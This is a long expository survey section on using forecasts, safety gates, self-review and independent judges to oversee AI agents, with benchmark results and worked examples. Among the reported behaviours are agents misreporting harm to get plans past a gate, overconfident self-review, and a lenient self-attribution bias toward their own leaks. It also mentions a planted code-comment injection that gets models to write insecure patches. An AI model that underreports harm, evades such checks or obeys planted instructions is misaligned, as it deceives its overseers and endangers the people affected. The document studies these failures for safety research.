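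### Optional advice and binding checks

Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent got no forecasts and relied on its own reasoning. In the second, it could request a world model's forecast for a planned action and choose whether to use it. In the third, a gate blocked any checked action whose predicted risk was too high and sent it back for revision, as SafePred does.

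Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's private details. Without a forecast, it may not notice them. If forecasts are optional advice, the agent may ask for one, receive a warning and publish anyway. If the checks are binding, a correct forecast prevents publication until the agent has removed the details.

The tests used two environments. The first, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has 210 digital tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are harmless, but each task contains plausible wrong targets, and hidden rules determine which tools and records the agent may use and what information it may share. *Safety adherence* is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with each breach of these rules. Task completion is scored similarly, with credit for partial success.

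The second environment, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks in a physics simulator. It checks safety during the task as well as at the end. For example, an agent that wipes a stained plate only after putting an apple on it fails the check, even though the final scene looks fine. *Safe success* is the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the task and passes every safety check that applies.

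Four models acted as agents, and in the main comparison each also made its own forecasts. The three numbers in each cell are the results with no forecasts, with optional advice and with binding checks, in that order.

| Acting model | Digital tasks, safety adherence | Digital tasks, completion | Household tasks, safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
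| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

Binding checks raised safety adherence for all four models in the digital tasks, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their tasks. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved.

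In the household tests, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Chance or the mere mention of the tool must have caused this, so differences of about that size are weak evidence that forecasts help or hurt. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is stronger evidence.

The digital results look steadier. Qwen's adherence scores without forecasts stayed within 2 points of each other across three sets of results (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8), so its 8.3-point gain with binding checks is probably real. Its loss with optional advice also looks real, because it recurred with other forecasting models. Adherence fell by 3.4 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, 5.9 when Gemini made them and 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Binding checks raised adherence with all three forecasting models.

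Binding checks increased the average number of tokens per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3. In the household tasks, the factor was 3.2. An operator might accept this increase before an agent deletes a database, but probably not for every routine file operation.

### High accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven forecasting models the situation and a proposed action from a recorded run, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. Four were the acting models, and the others were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate the environments in which agents work. The researchers took the correct answers from the rest of the recorded run.

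The obvious measure, accuracy, is the share of all answers that are correct. It is misleading when most actions are safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a forecasting model gives these illustrative results:

| | Model predicts risk | Model predicts no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action is risky | 20 | 30 |
| Action is safe | 10 | 940 |

The model is right 960 times, so its accuracy is 96%. But its *recall*, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 40%. A program that labeled every action safe would have 95% accuracy and 0% recall.

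Now suppose a second model catches 45 of the 50 risky actions but also raises 95 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 90%, but it misses 5 risks instead of 30. Because it catches 25 more risks than the first model and raises 85 more false alarms, it is the better choice if missing a risk is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for deletions that nobody can undo.

Among the seven models, too, relatively high accuracy often came with weak recall, and some less accurate models caught risks more consistently. An operator who chose a forecasting model by its accuracy could therefore pick one that misses more risks.

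A forecast can also correctly warn of a risk but identify the wrong problem. If it flags a report's length when the real problem is the private details in it, the agent may shorten the report and still publish the details. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often the predicted and actual violations shared at least one rule, across all cases where either the forecast or the record indicated a risk. Giving the forecasting model the full rules for the task could improve both this measure and recall. In the household tasks, both were particularly low when the model had only general safety guidance or rules from other tasks.

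Even good recall is an average over many cases. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *False Prophets* that a world model that improves planning can still make individual errors with disastrous consequences, and that some of these errors are inherent in approximating an environment.

### Why looking further ahead is harder

In the digital tasks, the models predicted risk up to six steps ahead, counting the proposed action as the first. Several caught far fewer risks after the first step, even when their accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed relatively stable when it judged later steps directly, and in the household tasks, some models' results recovered at later steps.

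One reason for the decline is that the model is given the proposed action but has to predict the later ones. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a summary, publish it with people's names in it and then confirm that it has finished. Only the third action breaks a rule. To forecast this from the first action, the model has to predict that the agent will publish the summary, that it will leave the names in, and that it will do so at the third step.

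The scoring requires more exact timing than a guardrail does. If the model predicts publication at the second step and it happens at the third, the warning counts as a false alarm at the second step and a miss at the third, even though a warning one step early would still help. The scores therefore probably understate how useful the longer forecasts are, though an operator can't tell from them by how much.

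Errors can also accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance that a forecast of $n$ steps is entirely correct is $0.95^n$, or 77% for five steps and 60% for ten. A model can instead predict the later result directly, as SafePred does. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) explains that this is hard to learn because the model must keep track of changes that affect one another, and because training that checks only the final result reveals little about where a forecast went wrong.

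Zhao and colleagues tried both methods, and neither was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, the step-by-step method was more accurate at the sixth step, while the direct method caught more risks.

Long forecasts can work well in simpler environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs from text-based worlds. In a household game, a trained model predicted the next state exactly in 99.9% of cases, while the best untrained model, given three examples, did so in 77%. Agents then carried out whole tasks inside the trained models' simulations, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environments. In three worlds with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as the same agents did when acting there directly. In a simulated online shop, whose search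 results are much harder to predict, the figure was 67%.

Zhao and colleagues did not train their forecasting models on the two test environments, so models with such training might forecast better. To train one, an operator would need many recorded runs from the server in question, including runs with the rare actions that caused harm.

### Altered forecasts

A correct forecast matters only if it affects what the agent does. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues kept the binding checks in the digital tasks but changed what the agent and the gate received. A forecast contains a verdict, which the gate uses to allow or block an action, and an explanation, which helps the agent revise its plan. In four versions, they kept the verdict but deleted the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. In a fifth, they inverted the whole forecast, so the gate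 blocked actions the world model had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky.

In another test, the system observed the proposed action's result instead of forecasting it. It carried out the action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result before deciding whether to allow the real action. Each cell in the table gives safety adherence first, then task completion.

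| What the gate used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8, 83.6 | 64.4, 85.7 | 69.5, 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecasts | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |

Every model had its highest adherence when the forecasts were inverted. This is probably because most proposed actions are safe, so an inverted gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Gemini had a perfect safety score but completed less than 5% of its work.

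When unrelated text replaced the real explanation, Qwen's adherence rose 3.5 points to 88.6, but its completion fell by 10.5 points. GLM's adherence also rose, and its completion fell, when the explanation was missing, garbled or irrelevant. Gemini did worse on both measures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without valid predictive content. That is true of the explanations, but all these versions kept the real verdict. Qwen and GLM could break fewer rules without a useful explanation because the gate still stopped them, but they completed less, presumably because they didn't know what to change.

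Adherence should therefore be read together with completion. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues multiply adherence by a weighted mix of other scores, with completion weighted at 70%. A rough version of this, multiplying Qwen's average adherence by its average completion and dividing by 100, gives 64 without forecasts, 70 with ordinary forecasts, 64 with irrelevant explanations and 12 with inverted forecasts. By this measure, ordinary forecasts helped Qwen even though they did not give it the highest adherence.

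The results suggest that much of the safety gain comes from the gate's power to stop actions, and less from the agent's understanding of what would happen. The same kind of forecast brought no consistent gain when offered as optional advice. It is unclear how much the verdict's accuracy contributes. Zhao and colleagues did not test a gate that blocked actions at random, as often as the real one does, which would help settle this. If the random gate raised adherence just as much, interruption alone would explain the gain.

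The sandbox results show that accurate feedback can help at least some agents. Gemini's adherence was 10 points higher with the sandbox than with ordinary forecasts, and it completed slightly more. Adherence did not improve for Qwen or GLM. All three still broke rules later in their runs, and Zhao and colleagues infer that checking one action does not make the whole run safe. Another explanation may be that some actions were exempt from checking, or that the sandbox did not check every rule the benchmark scored.

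### What agents do with advice

When advice was optional in the digital tasks, the agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs. They proposed something different afterwards in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, but the rate at which they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one was only 0% to 20%. These rates have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied together, but they do show that the agents changed their plans after a warning much more often than they made them safe.

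Zhao and colleagues also describe runs in which agents treated a forecast as permission. In one, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked about filing it. The forecast showed no private data and a risk of zero. The agent filed the report without checking further, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule, which the forecast had not predicted. Such cases are not typical, since the agents repeated the same action after only 5% to 12% of consultations.

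In a household run with binding checks, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, with advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not support this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was as dangerous as before. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

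Agents can foresee some hazards without a separate world model. In one run, an agent without forecasts switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it reasoned that water and electricity were dangerous together. Lu and colleagues found that telling agents to list hazards before planning improved safety by an average of 9.3% but reduced task success by 9.4%. The trade-off between safety and task success can therefore occur without forecasts from a separate world model.

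### A perfect simulator that agents seldom use

Agents can fail to benefit even from perfect forecasts, so poor forecasts cannot explain all of these problems. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text try out actions in a simulator that exactly copied their environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, finding a location in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The models either had no simulator, had the option to use it, or were told to use it before every real action. The table gives results for five of the nine models.

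| Model | Runs in which it chose to simulate | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with compulsory simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |

Optional access to the simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models and raised it slightly for two. Requiring the models to use it lowered average success for all nine. On a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it.

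Agents often repeated the same simulation or kept replanning without acting, and sometimes they misread the result. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15%. They also found that runs with more simulations tended to be less successful, though simulation may not be the cause, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard. GPT-4o labelled the causes of success and failure, and its labels matched the researchers' on the main cause in 82% of the 60 cases they checked.

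The compulsory condition probably makes simulation look worse than it is. Each run was limited to 15 turns, and every simulated action used one. GPT-5-mini's runs in this condition lasted 13.3 turns on average, and nearly 10 of these were simulations, which left fewer than four for real actions. Running out of turns may be the main reason its success rate collapsed. A guardrail that gave the agent extra turns for forecasts would avoid this problem, though the forecasts would still use compute.

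These models are no longer current, but newer ones also rarely ask for advice, so optional advice can do little to protect people. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra asked for advice in none of its runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in fewer than 1%, Qwen3.5-27B in 7% and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 16%.

Qian and colleagues observe that agents tend to use a simulator to confirm a single guess, and suggest that agents simulate several possibilities and compare them. On the shared server, the agent would simulate deleting the files, compressing them and leaving them alone, rather than only checking whether deletion looks safe.

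Sometimes an agent needs to know about the present more than the future. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is about to change lanes but cannot see its blind spot. A simulation may show a safe lane change because it happens to generate an empty blind spot. Telling the car that the blind spot's contents are unknown would be more useful, so that it checks first. In small text-based games, agents performed better when they could query the world model about what was known and what was uncertain in the current state. Similarly, if the disk cleaner learns that nobody has established whether the other team uses the folder, it has a reason to ask them.

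### Forecasts that involve other people

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues directly measure harm to outsiders. Some rules in the digital tasks protect outsiders, such as those against disclosing private information. But safety adherence, like SafePred's risk score, reflects rule-breaking rather than the harm it causes. The household checks, which cover things like stoves, plates and power strips, protect whoever lives in the house but don't estimate how an action would affect each resident. The simulator study measures only whether agents complete their tasks.

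The studies also don't test whether a world model can predict what other people will do while the agent acts. Ni, Liu and colleagues investigated this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the next board. It got the whole board right 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 20.8% when given just one player's. In movement phases, where orders interact most, the figures were 30.8% and 1.8%. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

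The gap widened when the model had to build on its own predictions. After five rounds, it scored 94 out of 100 for placing pieces correctly when it knew everyone's orders and 55 when it didn't. Diplomacy players try to outwit one another, so colleagues on a shared server are probably easier to predict. But the agent will seldom know their plans, and the harm from a deletion often depends on what they do next.

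Ni and colleagues also changed one player's orders and had models predict what difference this would make. When the change made no difference, two trained models that were given only that player's orders predicted a difference 52% and 60% of the time. These rates fell to 33% and 29% when the models were given the other players' orders. Without those orders, a model can predict different behavior from the other players in each version and attribute the resulting difference to the one player's change.

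The same mistake would undermine any comparison with a baseline. Suppose the disk cleaner's world model predicts that a colleague makes a backup in the future where the agent does nothing, but not in the one where it deletes the folder. The comparison will then attribute the loss to the deletion, even though it depends partly on the missing backup. Using the same assumptions about the colleague in both futures would prevent this, except where the colleague would really react to the deletion.

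Comparing more options doesn't necessarily help either. When an agent used a trained model to choose among up to ten sets of orders, without knowing anyone else's orders, the predicted benefit of its choice grew with the number of options, but the actual benefit barely changed. The option with the best forecast is often one the model overrated. An agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted harm faces the same problem, because some actions look harmless only because the forecast leaves out the people they would hurt.

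## How well an agent judges its own plans

After an agent forecasts the effects of a plan, the model that made the plan often also judges whether it is acceptable. Coding agents review their own changes, and assistants with tools decide whether their proposed actions are safe. *Self-evaluation* is an agent's assessment of the safety or correctness of its own proposed action. It takes little extra computation because the model has already read the relevant material, but whatever led the model to a bad plan can also distort its review.

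### The same action in two places

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten language models' ratings of an action change with its place in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

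In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct the patches were. The researchers then ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They scored the ratings by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses.

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. In the same turn, they therefore put about 11 in 100 pairs of correct and incorrect patches in the wrong order, compared with 1 in 100 in a new conversation. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches.

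In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that instructed the model to write something insecure, then asked it whether to approve the patches in which it had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards caution were five to ten times less common than large shifts towards leniency.

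The bias does not appear in every model and setting. When the researchers presented fixed essays as the models' own work, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average. The tasks were also short and simple, so the size of the effect in long, multi-step runs is unknown.

### Why a label changes little and more reasoning doesn't help

Khullar and colleagues also left the patch in the user's message and added a sentence saying who had written it. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the sentence named the model itself, named another model or was missing. Ratings shifted much more when the patch was the model's own earlier reply, but the shift often disappeared when they put another model's patch in place of that reply. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, for example, the AUROC for other models' patches was 0.99 both in the user's message and in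 the earlier reply.

Telling a model that it wrote an answer therefore does not reproduce the conditions that cause the bias. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model somehow recognises its own answer and that producing it acts as a commitment, but they have not identified the mechanism. Models may learn to continue a conversation consistently, which would favour approving an earlier reply over condemning it. When a user's message only labels an answer as the model's, there is no earlier reply to be consistent with.

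The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. The same explanation could apply here, because the reasoning takes place in the same conversation, so whatever biases the rating can bias the reasoning too. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, perhaps because it made the conversation less like the one in which the model had produced the action.

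The bias is easy to miss because a developer who tests a reviewer on stored examples from other models may measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy a self-reviewer that achieves 0.89.

### Mistakes that the proposer and the judge share

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful. If an independent judge misses 10% of these, the share of all proposals that are harmful and get through is

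$$0.02\times0.10=0.002$$

or 0.2%. If the agent judges its own proposals and misses 60% of the harmful ones, the share is 1.2%. Over 10,000 proposals, that is 120 harmful actions instead of 20.

An agent can miss many of its own harmful plans when it reviews them. If it tries to avoid harm, it has usually already discarded the plans it recognised as harmful, so the harmful plans left are those it misjudged. For example, if a disk-cleaning agent proposes deleting a folder because it doesn't know that a payroll script reads it, it will review the plan with the same gap in its knowledge.

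*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of misjudgement on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate by the reviewer | AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
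| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The patches did not appear in the conversation as the reviewers' own earlier replies, so the conversation's structure cannot explain the reviewers' overconfidence. Their judgments were close to guessing, far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in new conversations. These tasks were harder, with solutions averaging 107 lines across about four files, so a reviewer that is reliable on simpler problems may be nearly useless on hard ones.

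Estimates made before anyone wrote a patch tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a patch that looked sound, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

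### Why the lowest forecast is usually too low

As the Diplomacy tests suggested, an agent that picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose two plans would each do 10 units of harm, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Both forecasts are right on average. But in three cases out of four, at least one forecast is 6, and the agent picks a plan with that forecast. The forecast for the chosen plan therefore averages 8, while its actual harm is still 10. With ten such plans, the lowest forecast is almost always 6.

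In general, if $\hat h_k$ is the forecast harm of plan $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k \hat h_k\big]\le\min_k\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h_k\big]$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a term from Smith and Winkler (2006). *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses the same problem in experiments, where the treatment with the best measured result tends to do worse in later use. It also distinguishes an overoptimistic estimate from a wrong choice. In the example, the choice makes no difference because the two plans are equally harmful.

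The underestimate matters when the agent compares the forecast with a limit. Suppose the operator allows any plan with a forecast of up to 8, and a single plan with a true harm of 10 has a 50% chance of passing. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest forecast from ten equally harmful ones, that plan has a 99.9% chance of passing. Repeated revision has the same effect when a guardrail rejects a plan and the agent keeps revising it. If every version is just as harmful and each check has an independent 10% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65%.

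Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted harm can also favour the worst plan. Suppose nine plans each do 10 units of harm and have accurate forecasts. A tenth plan does 60, but the world model sometimes omits a script from its forecast and predicts 5, so the agent picks that plan. A second forecast for the chosen plan would help if its errors were independent of those in the first, but a second run of the same model may omit the same script.

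### People the agent does not represent

As with missing value functions, a party missing from the agent's model gets zero weight in its forecast of total harm. Suppose the disk cleaner knows about two teams but not about an external auditor who reads an archive once a year. Deleting temporary files would cause the teams 3 units of harm, while deleting the archive would cause them none but would cause the auditor 40. The agent deletes the archive, and it may be very confident that this is harmless because it has checked the effects on both teams carefully.

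Running more simulations makes an agent's forecast more precise, but it doesn't add a party the agent left out, such as an auditor. Self-evaluation doesn't help either if the agent considers only the same parties when it reviews its plan.

An agent can allow for its ignorance by adding a fixed amount to the harm it predicts whenever it doesn't know who uses a file. This makes it more careful with unfamiliar files, but it still needs outside information to tell an auditor's archive from an abandoned one.

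### When a low harm report earns more reward

Training can teach an agent to report less harm than its own information supports. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a task, and a gate blocks any plan that the agent itself rates as harmful. If its plan is harmful, the agent gets nothing for reporting this accurately and 10 for underreporting the harm. If an audit detects a false report with probability $q$ and the penalty is $L$, underreporting earns $10-qL$ on average. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 200 for accurate reporting to earn more. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so it can produce underreporting that nobody intended.

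The usual way to encourage accurate forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting their actual belief. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) gives the quadratic rule as an example. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$ lowers their expected score by $2(p-q)^2$.

That loss is tiny compared with the reward for the task. If the agent believes that the probability of harm is 30% and the gate blocks plans at 20% or higher, reporting 19% lowers its expected score by only 0.024 but lets it earn the task reward of 10. An agent that honestly reports a harmful plan may also get no score for its forecast, since a blocked plan has no outcome to compare the forecast with.

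*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a similar problem in companies, where someone may misreport the expected demand for a product to steer research money to their own division. It develops scoring rules that give even such experts an incentive to report honestly. To use this approach with an agent, a designer would have to offset what the agent gains from approval. A simpler solution is to have a separate model estimate harm and give that model no reward when the task succeeds.

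### Honest mistakes and deliberate misreports

A harm rating of 1 out of 10 for deleting the payroll folder can be an honest mistake, if nothing the agent has read mentions the payroll script. It can also be a deliberate misreport, if the agent has worked out that the script will fail and gives a low rating to get approval. Better information about the server corrects only the honest mistake. (An agent may also report the harm accurately and go ahead anyway, which is not a failure of judgement.)

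Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. The benchmark first elicits what a model believes, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so an agent that gets better at predicting harm will not necessarily report it more honestly.

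An operator could use the same method on the server by asking the model to rate the deletion in a neutral conversation, and again when a high rating would block the task. If both ratings are too low, the model probably lacks information. If only the second is too low, the report is unreliable, but this alone does not prove intent, because self-attribution bias can also make a model's answers differ between conversations. Khullar and colleagues found this bias in models that they consider very unlikely to be scheming.

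The pattern over many cases is better evidence of whether an agent's low ratings come from ignorance or misreporting. An agent that doesn't know the effects of its plans should give low ratings whether or not they help it, while one that is misreporting should give them mostly where a higher rating would block the task.

### Review by a fresh copy or a different model

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and the relevant transcript into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This simple step removes the position that triggers self-attribution bias. But the same model still does the rating, with the same knowledge gaps and any tendency to under-report that it learned in training. The reviewers in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues worked separately and were still badly overconfident.

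*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review in the original conversation with review in a new one, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. The *F1* score, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one. The difference was not significant. This doesn't contradict the results of Khullar and colleagues, because the errors were planted and not the model's own, and the two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request.

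Changing the question a reviewer is asked can help more than changing the conversation. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failing patches that received a confident estimate of success fell from 72% to 45%. Two of the three models lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for both, so it became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. For an agent's effects on others, the equivalent would be to ask whom the plan could hurt instead of whether it is safe.

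A different model may miss different errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Filtering a model's answers through its own judgement improved accuracy least, and filtering them through a model from another family improved it most. Checking helped less when the solver and checker were more similar. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Song found that a review by a fresh copy plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh copies caught 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model's ability may explain part of the gain.

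Different models still share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

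Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, where 0 means that they make unrelated errors and 1 that they always err together, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main panel consisted of five openly available models, each with two styles of prompt. Its correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. The table compares panels on 400 pairs of responses, where each judge had to pick the better one.

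| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges were each wrong 8% of the time, they would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. When one erred, the other would usually err too. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would make every accurate judge look wrong.

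A reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its independence. The three leading models provide less independent evidence than the mixed panel, but their majority was right more often because each model is more accurate. An operator should therefore choose a reviewer by how many of this agent's harmful proposals it catches. A reviewer from a different provider may still miss them, and so may a different type of system, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

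Agreement between models can even be a sign that they are wrong. Before attempting the programming tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction for 87% of them, nearly always success, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Asking the affected party and outside review

A team often knows what it needs, while another model can only guess. Asking the team can correct a wrong forecast about how the plan would affect it, and the team may mention someone the agent overlooked. But the agent has to know whom to ask, so asking doesn't help the auditor unless a team mentions them. The agent also has to describe the plan accurately. If it asks whether anyone needs "the old logs" and the folder also contains payroll data, a truthful "no" doesn't mean that nobody needs the folder.

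The agent may benefit from understating the harm, but an affected team that wants to keep its disk space also has a reason to exaggerate it. Asking either one for evidence, such as which script reads the folder, helps because someone else can check it.

Outside reviewers with no stake in the task can do that checking. They can use records the agent never saw, add parties missing from its list, and compare its past forecasts with what happened. Testing an action in a sandbox gives them evidence that does not depend on the agent's opinion. Random audits also raise the chance of detecting a false report. In the earlier example, auditing half the reports instead of 5% would reduce the penalty needed from 200 to 20.

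Reviewers cannot examine every routine action, and they lose much of their independence if they read only the agent's summary. The plan with the lowest forecast is especially worth reviewing, because its forecast is the most likely to be too low.

### A harm estimator with no stake in the task

An automatic reviewer could examine every action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that estimates harm cautiously, using many theories of how the world works. If the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory, it cannot underestimate the risk as long as the correct theory is among those counted as plausible.

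Suppose the estimator has three theories about a folder, with illustrative numbers:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 70% | 1% |
| Another team reads it every month | 25% | 40% |
| Tonight's payroll needs it | 5% | 95% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 15%. The cautious estimator instead takes the highest risk among the plausible theories. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.1$, it drops the payroll theory, because that theory's 5% probability is less than a tenth of the combined 100%, and it estimates the risk at 40%. With $\alpha=0.04$, it keeps the payroll theory and estimates the risk at 95%.

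Let $H=1$ mean that harm occurs, $x$ the situation and proposed action, $D$ the data so far, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $I^\alpha$ the set of plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau_i,D)$$

provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the probability the estimator gave the true theory before seeing any data. If that probability was 10% and the operator accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a minimum for its starting probability. If the true theory is missing from the list, the bound does not apply.

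The bound covers every moment and every proposed action at once, so an agent cannot defeat it by searching thousands of plans for a low estimate. In theory, this solves the problem of selecting underestimates, but only if the estimator calculates the probabilities exactly. Real systems would approximate them with a neural network, and the search could then find the approximation's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with avoiding too much caution and turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something the estimator can calculate.

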